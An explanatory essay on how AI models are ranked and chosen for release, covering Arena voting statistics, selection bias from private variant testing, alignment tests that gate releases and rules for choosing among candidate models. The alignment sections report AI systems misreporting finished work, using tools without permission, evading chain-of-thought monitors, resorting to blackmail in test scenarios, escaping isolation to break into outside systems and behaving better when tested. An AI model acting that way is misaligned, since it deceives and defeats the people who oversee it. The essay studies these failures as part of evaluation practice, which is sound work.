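A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them or for a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives every competitor a single rating. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, if two models have ratings R_i and R_j, the expected share of votes for model i is

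P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)),

counting a tie as half a win. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56 and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the higher-rated model should get 64% of the votes. A gap of 10 points gives it only 51.4%.

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. These ratings also predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, then A should get 76% of the votes against C.

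This prediction is less reliable for closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the ratings implied, so a predicted 55% win rate becomes 57%. This multiplier excludes ties and falls to 1.19 if they count as half wins, as they do on the Arena. Votes are probably more decisive than predicted because people comparing near-copies judge only the few details that differ.

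A developer choosing among its own variants would therefore learn most from direct votes between them. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's rules as of April 2026, requires every comparison to include at least one publicly available model, so the developer has to compare private variants indirectly, through their results against other models.

Voters also tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the site's default ranking has adjusted for length and formatting since May 2025, so a developer gains less by picking its wordiest variant.

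### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 Arena comparisons between January and March 2025, usually asking the models who had trained them. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these questions did not affect the ratings. Twenty-seven private models identified themselves as Meta's in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4. Google had ten private models and Amazon had seven. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for questions about images.

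Models can be wrong about who made them, and two of Meta's 27 identified themselves only once. But the organisers, then called LMArena, did not dispute this count, though they disputed several other claims in the paper.

Several of the paper's authors, including the first, worked at Cohere, which develops competing models named Command and Aya. The paper discloses this and says the study grew out of Cohere's suspicion that its Aya Expanse model was appearing in too few comparisons. The organisers have a commercial interest too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 their company was earning $100 million a year from paid evaluations.

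### How much of the gain is real

Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they simulated the benefit of testing several. They drew each variant's true rating from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, took the highest, and averaged it over 100 repetitions. With ten variants, the best was about 100 points above the mean.

This result depends on how much the variants differ. The best of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65. Two variants picked at random would then differ by 73 points on average, enough for the better one to get 60% of the votes. An appendix to the revised paper reports a smaller gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27.

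In both cases, the simulation draws true ratings and adds no voting noise. The winner is therefore better than the average variant, at least to Arena voters, and none of the 100 points is selection bias in the sense used earlier. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note evidently written by the organisers, makes the same objection and adds that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

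Selection bias comes from noise in the votes. According to Singh and colleagues, a rating based on n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The table applies the selection-bias formula from the first section to ten variants with 3,000 votes each, under different assumptions about their true spread.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real part | Selection bias |
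| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (identical variants) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 65 | 100 | 100 | under 1 |

As before, the bias is largest when the candidates are equally good. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula gives 14 for 50 identical variants. Singh and colleagues give 18 because they use the shortcut that overestimates the expected maximum.

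The organisers are right that the headline figure of 100 points does not measure bias, but unequal access can still distort the ranking. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer tested several variants and outranked a rival that entered only one, even though the rival's models were better on average. That ranking may suit someone choosing a chatbot, since the top model is the one voters like best, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which company trains better models.

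Even a small bias matters when ratings are close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a November 2026 ranking in which the top three models had 1527, 1520 and 1513 points. An extra 11 points would have lifted the seventh-placed model, at 1503, to third. The site warns readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties.

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tested, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer convincing. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because models that make the same mistakes give a developer fewer chances to get lucky. In their illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants require the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. Their calculation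 is for benchmarks with fixed questions, whereas variants on the Arena get different prompts and voters, so their errors are probably more independent.

They also tested 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark scores. All but three were too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had tested hidden variants. One of the three was the top model's lead. In the simplest version of the test, it could remain significant with up to roughly 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27.

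### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues also submitted their own models to the Arena. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena objected that the paper had left out the confidence intervals. It gives the identical copies' ratings as 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of 27 and about 20 points. If these are 95% intervals, identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in three. The gap is therefore ordinary noise, as LMArena says, but it was enough to move a model past four competitors.

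The 38-point gap between the two different versions is harder to attribute to noise. If their ratings were as uncertain as those of the identical copies, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Some of the gap is probably real, and a developer that released the higher-rated version would probably have released the one that Arena voters preferred. But one pair is weak evidence of how much a typical developer's candidates differ, and Meta's 27 variants could have differed much less or much more than these two.

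### Training on Arena data

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena visitors send to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public parameters together received 29.7%. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

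To see how useful such data is, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from the Arena. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts written by Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
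| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's summary describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied that an AI judge had scored a fixed set of prompts, so the experiment does not show that a model's Arena rating would rise as much. The objection is fair, although earlier work found that ArenaHard rankings closely match the Arena's.

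The experiment suggests that a model can learn to please one group of voters. Training on that group's conversations greatly improved answers to other prompts from the same group, without improving general knowledge as measured by MMLU. But MMLU is a weak test of whether the improvement carries over to other people, because a model can become clearer and better organised for everyone without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. Comparing the three models on prompts from a different group, such as office workers or schoolteachers, would have tested this directly.

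Arena visitors are not typical chatbot users. According to Singh and colleagues, they are disproportionately software developers and often pose puzzles and maths questions. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded work on long documents. The mix of visitors also changes over time. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a variant chosen in one year might not have won in the next.

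### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But as *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out, Meta had optimised this version for conversation, and the version people could download was a different one.

LMArena then added the public version, which The Decoder (2025) found in 32nd place on 12 April. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's announcement did attribute the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but in a sentence promoting Maverick's performance for its cost, so readers could easily have assumed they would get the same model.

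The fall of 30 places probably exaggerates how much worse the public version was, because many models had nearly equal ratings. The Decoder notes that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above widely used Claude models, which suggests that Arena ratings poorly predict which models people choose for work.

The public version ranked lower because it was a different model, not because of selection bias. More votes on the experimental version might have confirmed its high rating. The private scores were never public, so it is also unknown whether Meta chose the experimental version because it had scored best among the 27 private variants.

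### The organisers' reply and the later rules

LMArena rejected the claim that it had secretly favoured large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many private variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. LMArena also defended private testing in a statement quoted by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

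Singh and colleagues proposed five changes. The table compares them with Arena's rules a year later.

| Proposal | Rules in April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish every tested variant's score permanently | Only the developer sees the scores of private variants |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed number, subject to capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
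| Choose comparisons that most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with more for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Of these proposals, permanently publishing all scores would do the most to reveal selection. If readers knew that a winner was the best of 27 variants and could see the other 26 scores, they could estimate the real spread and the likely bias. But publication would discourage developers from trying risky ideas in public, and they might do more of their testing elsewhere.

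The organisers made other changes that address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a model ranked before its public release must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until voters have tested the public version.

### Fresh votes after selection

Arena's main safeguard against selection bias is to collect new votes after a developer has chosen which variant to release. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The 2026 rules extend the label to any model that the site tested anonymously before release, but do not specify how many votes are needed to remove it.

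Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants with 3,000 votes each and releases the one with the highest rating. That rating will be about 10 points too high on average. A rating calculated only from new votes has no such bias, because those votes played no part in the choice. Rescoring on fresh questions likewise removed the average bias in Hu and Tang's experiments.

If the site instead combines old and fresh votes, some bias remains. With 2,000 fresh votes, the 3,000 old ones are 60% of the total, so about 6 of the 10 points remain. With 20,000 fresh votes, about 1 point remains. LMArena describes the bias as shrinking towards zero as fresh votes accumulate, which suggests that it combines old and fresh votes.

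A rating based only on the fresh votes is fairer for comparing competitors, because its errors are equally likely to help or hurt the developer that tested many variants, while the errors in a rating based on all the votes mostly favour that developer. Using all the votes does make the rating less noisy. In this example, the typical error is about 7.0 points with all 5,000 votes and 7.8 points with only the 2,000 fresh ones.

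New votes also cannot quickly show which of two closely rated models is better. Arena would need about 39,000 votes for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points, like the one measured between the top two models in November 2026.

Collecting fresh votes also doesn't help if the developer has already rejected a better variant that was unlucky in the first round. A developer can reduce this risk by sending its best two or three variants to a second round and choosing between them based on those votes, but it then needs a third set of votes to report the winner's score.

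Selection bias also arises when a developer releases one update after another and advertises whichever ranks highest, even if each release gets fresh votes. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and Google regained the lead with another model on the 21st.

Fresh votes also come from the same kinds of people, with many of the same questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A model trained on last month's prompts therefore has an advantage on this month's. Even if every prompt were new, a variant chosen to suit Arena voters would still do well with them and might disappoint other users. An A/B test on the company's own customers would reach the right people, but it could reward flattery, as OpenAI's did.

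Voters also cannot penalise faults they do not notice. Someone who asks a model to fix a program may read a confident report of success and vote for it without running the program. In October 2026, Arena added a separate alignment ranking to address such problems, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The ranking covers whether models take actions users did not request, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report finishing a task.

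## Releases decided by alignment tests

An Arena voter may not notice that a model has falsely reported finishing a task. A developer can test for such faults before release and reject any model that fails, however well it scores elsewhere. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that faults in behaviour could block a release. In September 2026 it cancelled a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people want it to. However, passing these tests may be weak evidence of good behaviour if the developer keeps training a model until it passes.

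### Limits instead of weights

The general form of selection by hard threshold is

maximise Q(x) subject to R_k(x) ≤ c_k for every k,

where x is a candidate model, Q(x) is the quality the developer most wants, R_k(x) is how often the model shows the k-th kind of bad behaviour, and c_k is the highest rate the developer will accept. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in Q can make up for any amount of bad behaviour. Under this rule no gain can make up for breaking a limit, but a model also gets no credit for staying far below one.

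Suppose the team with the four checkpoints wants the lowest factual loss among those with a format loss of at most 0.45. Only B and C qualify, and B has the lower factual loss, so the team picks B, which minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses would never select. But a small change in the limit can change the choice a lot. At 0.44, B no longer qualifies and the team has to take C, whose factual loss is 0.60, compared with 0.42 for B. At 0.19, no checkpoint qualifies, and the team has to keep its current model.

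Noise in test results matters most when a model's true failure rate is near the acceptable limit. Suppose a developer will accept a model that misreports its work in at most 1% of tasks, and a candidate's true rate is 2%. On a test of 200 tasks, the candidate would pass with two or fewer failures, which happens about 24% of the time. On 2,000 tasks, it would pass less than one time in 1,000. The developer could instead keep the short test and require zero failures. The candidate would then pass only 2% of the time, but a model with an acceptable true rate of 0.5% would fail the test 63% of the time.

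### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its assigned task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had and had not done and at asking permission before going ahead. It sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t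 Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives the same two reasons for shelving the model, citing a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today, calls the decision a delay, but Zeff writes that OpenAI would work on making future models safer instead. According to the Associated Press, GPT-6.1 had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The two are probably connected, because a model that tries other methods when the first one fails will finish more tasks but also find more methods that nobody approved.

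Neither model dominated the other, since GPT-6.1 was more capable and its predecessor was better behaved. A weighted sum would have favored GPT-6.1 if capability had carried enough weight, but the threshold excluded it. OpenAI gave up an improvement but still had GPT-6 Astra to offer.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI set the limit in the right place. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supports the decision to halt the rollout but notes that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomes the decision and argues that such choices need independent oversight.

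### Reviews before staff use and public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the period from training to public release. OpenAI divides this period into research, use by staff and public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards.

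| Move | Checks beforehand | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research to staff use | Tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions; replays of recorded Codex work; tests of how easily monitors can spot bad behaviour | The model can reach the internet, staff messages on Slack and OpenAI's source code |
| Staff use to public release | More alignment and safety tests; automated attacks; a review of alerts from staff use; outside testing for the most capable models | Many more people use the model, and some try to make it do harm |

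The first review matters because a model can do damage before its public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, since it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, isolation gives less protection, and OpenAI depends more on the model behaving well.

OpenAI has also proposed a check on training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation. OpenAI treats this as a goal and does not yet expect the same rigour as in aviation.

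Internal use can reveal faults that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring, then restored limited access. The model would have passed a release rule based only on the original tests.

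The thresholds are less rigid than the formula suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most dangerous capabilities, forbids releasing a model with a "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk, and someone has to decide what is sufficient. In the second version, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

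Some evidence suggests that the board's committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. This testimony is more informative than the written policy, because a company that never delays a model could have the same policy.

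### Small steps backwards

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Any new version may do better than the last on one alignment test and worse on another. Suppose a new model takes fewer improper actions than the old one but more often fails to mention what blocked its work, such as a missing file. Neither model dominates the other, so someone has to decide whether fewer improper actions justify more omissions, or whether both models are within the limits.

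The release of GPT-6 Astra involved a trade-off between safety measures. The model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found it harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Better behaviour reduces the need for monitoring but does not eliminate it, because monitoring also protects against faults that the behaviour tests missed.

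A rule that no safety measure may get worse from one model to the next would have blocked GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore probably applied a different standard when it rejected GPT-6.1 later that month for getting worse in two areas. It may use fixed limits, which GPT-6.1 exceeded and GPT-6 did not, or it may weigh the size of each decline against the benefits, which would be closer to a weighted sum than to a hard threshold.

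The strict rule would also block many models by accident. Suppose a new model is as well behaved as the old one, and the developer compares them on 20 independent measures, using a test that wrongly reports a decline 5% of the time. At least one measure will appear to have got worse in 64% of such comparisons (1 − 0.95²⁰). Fixed limits avoid this problem if the model is comfortably below them. But they allow behaviour to deteriorate slowly over several releases until it reaches a limit, so the developer still has reason to investigate declines.

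### Testing snapshots at Anthropic

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report published with the models in May 2025, describes running the same tests on many checkpoints during training. The results helped guide later training, but the card does not state a rule for when to stop training and release the model.

According to one contributor to the card's alignment assessment, Anthropic continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. It tried to rely more on tests that had not already influenced training, but it did not deliberately save any test for the end.

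A critic of the card objected that if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes most of the tests, the released model will have passed them whether or not it is well behaved. The model may have learned to behave well only in situations like those in the tests. Or it may be the first snapshot to pass by chance, with the same bad tendencies as the ones that failed. The critic did not think Claude Opus 4 was secretly dangerous, but saw little in the published tests that would have revealed such a danger.

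Another contributor replied that this was a poor description of how Anthropic had worked on Claude Opus 4. In most of the assessment, staff and automated programs searched for new situations in which the model would behave badly. Because this search had no fixed list of tests, training could not simply teach the model the answers. Anthropic also left some problems largely alone after finding them. When the model resorted to blackmail in some scenarios, for example, Anthropic tried to improve its character in general but did not train it on similar scenarios, because staff did not understand the cause and thought such training would be too narrow a fix.

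The contributor accepted part of the objection. Anthropic did train directly against some ordinary faults, such as complying with harmful requests. A developer that repeats its search until it finds nothing also indirectly creates the same problem, because the model may have learned to resist that way of searching. The contributor thought this problem would take longer to appear than with fixed tests, and that Anthropic had not repeated the process very much for this model.

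The same contributor also pointed out that the alignment assessment was never meant to prove that Claude Opus 4 was safe to release. The safety argument was mainly that the model, given the protections around it, was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried or if someone with basic technical training misused it. The alignment assessment was closer to a description of the model's faults.

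This defence becomes weaker as models improve. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human direction. The developer of such a capable model has to rely more on safeguards and on evidence that the model behaves well.

### When passing means less

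A simple calculation shows when the objection applies. Suppose a model is either sound or has a hidden tendency to misreport its work, and each is equally likely before testing. A sound model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time, and a flawed one passes 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is sound after it passes once is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.83.

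The table shows how this figure changes with the procedure, assuming that test results are independent of one another once we know whether a model is sound.

| What happened | Chance that the model is sound |
| --- | --- |
| One model passed one test | 83% |
| The team tested unrelated models and took the first to pass | 83% |
| The team tested ten snapshots that share any flaw, and knows only that at least one passed | 53% |
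| The team tested ten such snapshots, and all ten passed | Over 99% |
| Training on the tests raised flawed models' pass rate to 80%, and one model passed | 54% |
| The same model then passed a separate test, which flawed models pass 20% of the time | 85% |

Repeated testing does no harm in the second row, because one model's failure is no evidence about an unrelated model. Snapshots from a single training run, however, probably share many of the same faults. If all ten are flawed and each has a 20% chance of passing, at least one will pass 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the time, so at least one pass among the ten is hardly any evidence that they are sound.

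If one snapshot fails and the next from the same run passes, with no real change between them, the chance that they are sound is only 23%. A developer that reports only the final pass therefore makes the evidence look much better than it is, as a company does when it publishes only its best Arena variant.

Testing more snapshots can also strengthen the evidence, as the fourth row shows, if the developer takes every failure seriously rather than looking for one pass. The first contributor argued that if Claude Opus 4 had been hiding bad tendencies, they would probably have shown at some point during its development, and Anthropic had tested early snapshots as well as the final one. If tests revealed such tendencies in 20% of snapshots, tests of ten snapshots would all miss them only 11% of the time. The real chance of missing them is higher if the same tendencies are likely to stay hidden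 across snapshots.

The fifth row shows the case that most worries the critic, in which training has taught flawed models to pass the tests without fixing their flaws. A pass then raises the probability that a model is sound only from 50% to 54%.

But training on the tests can also fix the fault. Suppose it makes half of the flawed models sound and raises the pass rate of the rest to 80%. Then 75% of models are sound before the test, and 78% of those that pass are sound. The training has made many more models sound, but passing the test now adds almost no evidence that a model is one of them. A developer may therefore be right to train against a fault it has found, but it should use other evidence to judge whether the training worked.

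### Keeping some tests out of training

In the last row of the table, passing a separate test raises the chance that the model is sound from 54% to 85%, because training has not taught flawed models how to pass it. Barez likewise argues, in discussing GPT-6.1, that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

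The separate test must differ from the ones in training by more than its wording. For example, a developer that has trained a model to admit when a file is missing should also test whether it admits that a website was down or that it ran out of time. If the separate test is so similar to the training tests that flawed models pass it 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is sound to only 65%.

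When a model fails a separate test used to block releases, the developer will naturally try to fix the problem and test again, so the test starts to guide training. Even if the results don't influence training, a flawed model with a 20% chance of passing has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. The critic suggested using some tests much less often than others, ideally only once, after all other work is finished. Cancelling a model after it fails, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, avoids repeated attempts with that model. But if OpenAI used the same tests to improve GPT-6.2, a pass by GPT-6.2 would be weaker evidence than a pass by a model developed without them.

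In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded that summer by pausing some training for two weeks, strengthening its alignment training, and raising its test thresholds. Higher thresholds make a pass more informative because fewer flawed models can reach them. More alignment training should make models better, but it makes a pass less informative if the training resembles the tests.

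Real work is a good source of separate tests, since nobody designed it to match the training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and use as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. With the long-task model from July, for example, ordinary staff use exposed faults that the existing tests had missed. Staff also produce new Codex tasks every day, so OpenAI could keep the most recent ones out of training and replay them once with each finalist. These tasks would not represent everything customers do, and finding rare faults might take far more tasks than the finalists could complete in time.

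Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it than they would elsewhere, which weakens any selection based on tests.

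## Formal rules for choosing one model from a front

A hard threshold removes unacceptable models, but several candidates may pass. A formal rule chooses among them by calculation, using only their scores. Trustworthiness rankings of published language models are convenient for comparing such rules, because each model has many scores and most readers want a single recommendation.

### Preference sampling

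*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* proposes a rule modelled on a hiring panel, where every member names a favourite and the candidate with the most votes gets the job. Random weightings take the place of the panel:

1. Draw a weighting from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. Calculate every model's weighted sum with that weighting and record which model comes first.
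3. Repeat this thousands of times and choose the model that wins the largest share of the draws.

The user controls the draws through parameters α₁, …, α_K, one per measure. The average weight on measure k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α's. If every α is 1, all weightings are equally likely. Larger values keep the draws closer to their average, so they suit a user who is more certain about the weights.

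The paper tested the rule on two sets of published scores. TrustLLM rates 21 models on six qualities, such as truthfulness and privacy, and DecodingTrust rates eight models on eight qualities. With every α at 1, GPT-4 won 44.9% of the draws on TrustLLM and Llama 2 won 56.3% on DecodingTrust. On TrustLLM, raising privacy's α from 1 to 2 increased its average weight from 17% to 29% and put Llama 2 ahead with 44.0% of the draws. With privacy's α at 10, Llama 2 won 99.3%.

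A score of 44.9% is the share of weightings under which a model wins. Sampling more weightings makes that share more precise but doesn't make the underlying test scores more reliable. The rule also gives a narrow win the same credit as a wide one. Under one weighting that favoured robustness, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 71.9 to 71.8 on DecodingTrust, and a panel member with that weighting would have given GPT-4 the whole vote.

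Counting only first places can hide a good all-rounder. TrustLLM builds its six qualities from 31 more detailed measures, and the paper sampled weightings at both levels. Baidu's model ERNIE ranked second on a simple average but never came first under any of the sampled weightings. Open Assistant ranked 17th of 21 on the average but came first under 9.8% of the weightings, because it did best on fairness.

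### Models that never won

Removing dominated models left 11 models on TrustLLM and 7 on DecodingTrust. Only 5 of the 11 and 4 of the 7 ever ranked first in up to 100 million draws. The paper concludes that the others would never be the best model for any user, and that being on the Pareto front is therefore a poor sign of trustworthiness.

For some of these models, the conclusion is correct as long as users' preferences are weighted sums. No model dominated ERNIE on the six final TrustLLM scores, but a weighted average of GPT-4 (25%), Llama 2 13B (50%) and Llama 3 8B (25%) scores higher than ERNIE on all six. So at every weighting, at least one of those three models has a higher weighted sum than ERNIE, which makes ERNIE an unsupported point. According to the paper, every model on the front should eventually win as the number of draws grows, but an unsupported point can't win however many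 draws there are.

Other models lost only because the draws almost never included weightings that put them first. On the published DecodingTrust scores, six of the seven models on the front, all but Vicuna, win under some weighting. Falcon wins with 70% of the weight on fairness and 30% on machine ethics. RedPajama wins with 60% on fairness and 40% on one of the three robustness measures, and MPT wins if a little of that weight moves to stereotype bias. Two of the three models that never won in the draws are therefore the best choice for somebody with a weighted-sum preference.

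With eight measures and every α at 1, two particular measures get at least 95% of the weight only about once in ten million draws. Real users who care about only two measures are surely more common than that. A team that expects such users could set every α well below 1 to make lopsided weightings more likely.

### Worst loss and largest regret

The case against unsupported points is weaker if users' preferences are not weighted sums. Among the four invented checkpoints, A and C each win under half of random weightings, and B never wins. But suppose a user feeds the assistant's answers into other software, where one bad fault ruins the result however good the rest is. This user should choose the model with the lowest worst loss, which is B.

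B also has the smallest possible regret. The regret of choosing model x at weighting w is the gap between its weighted sum and the best one available:

R(x, w) = S_w(x) − min_y S_w(y).

The minimax regret rule chooses the model whose largest regret over all weightings is smallest. Regret is the difference between S_w(x) and the minimum of S_w(y) over y. Since S_w(x) is linear in w and the minimum is concave, regret is convex in w and reaches its maximum when all the weight is on a single loss. A model's largest regret is therefore the biggest gap, across the losses, between the model's own value and the lowest value in the pool.

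| Checkpoint | Random weightings won | Worst loss | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| C | 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | 0% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A limit of 0.46 on the second loss leads to B as well, as the limit of 0.45 did in the previous section.

The regret rule can suit a team even if its users have weighted-sum preferences, as long as the team doesn't know the weights and wants to avoid a large mistake. If every w is equally likely, B's weighted sum averages 0.435, compared with 0.40 for A and C. Choosing B is therefore worse by 0.035 on average, but it cuts the largest possible regret from 0.40 to 0.25.

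The rules also disagree about real models. These figures for the three strongest models come from the DecodingTrust scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 74.7 | 40.6 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 41.0 | 39.0 |

Llama 2 ranks first on the average and under preference sampling. GPT-3.5 ranks first under both cautious rules, because Llama 2 is almost 46 points behind the best model on machine ethics. But both cautious rules treat a point on machine ethics as equal to a point on toxicity, and the two may not be equivalent.

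### COPA and the use of ranks

When tasks are measured on different scales, one task can determine the overall ranking without anyone noticing. *COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025) describes an experiment with 14 training methods and five tasks. Researchers often compare such methods by averaging each one's percentage difference from a reference method over the tasks. On one task the reference method had almost no error, so small differences became huge percentages, and the overall ranking was identical to the ranking on that task alone.

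COPA replaces each raw score with a rank. For model x on measure k, let u_k(x) be the share of models in the pool that do better. It is 0 for the best model and about 0.5 for a typical one, whatever the units. The rule chooses the model with the lowest value of

[Σ_k (ω_k u_k(x))^p]^(1/p),

where the weights ω_k add up to 1. With p = 1 this is a weighted average of ranks. As p grows, the worst weighted rank counts for more, and at p = ∞ nothing else matters. That extreme can reach any model on the front, including unsupported points, while p = 1 can miss some. The weights also have a simple meaning. With p = ∞ and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, being in the top 25% on the first measure is worth the same as being in the top 75% on the second.

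Javaloy and colleagues applied COPA to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had 2,148 models, 487 of them on the front across six benchmarks and the carbon dioxide emitted in running the model. In a simpler version with just average performance and emissions, they compared four rules that gave the two equal importance:

| Rule | Base of the chosen model | Performance | CO₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of raw values | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 (top 1%) | 3.53 kg (top 87%) |
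| Sum after scaling by the best value | GPT-2 | 6.0 (top 91%) | 0.04 kg (top 0.1%) |
| Analytic hierarchy process | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 (top 7%) | 0.62 kg (top 21%) |
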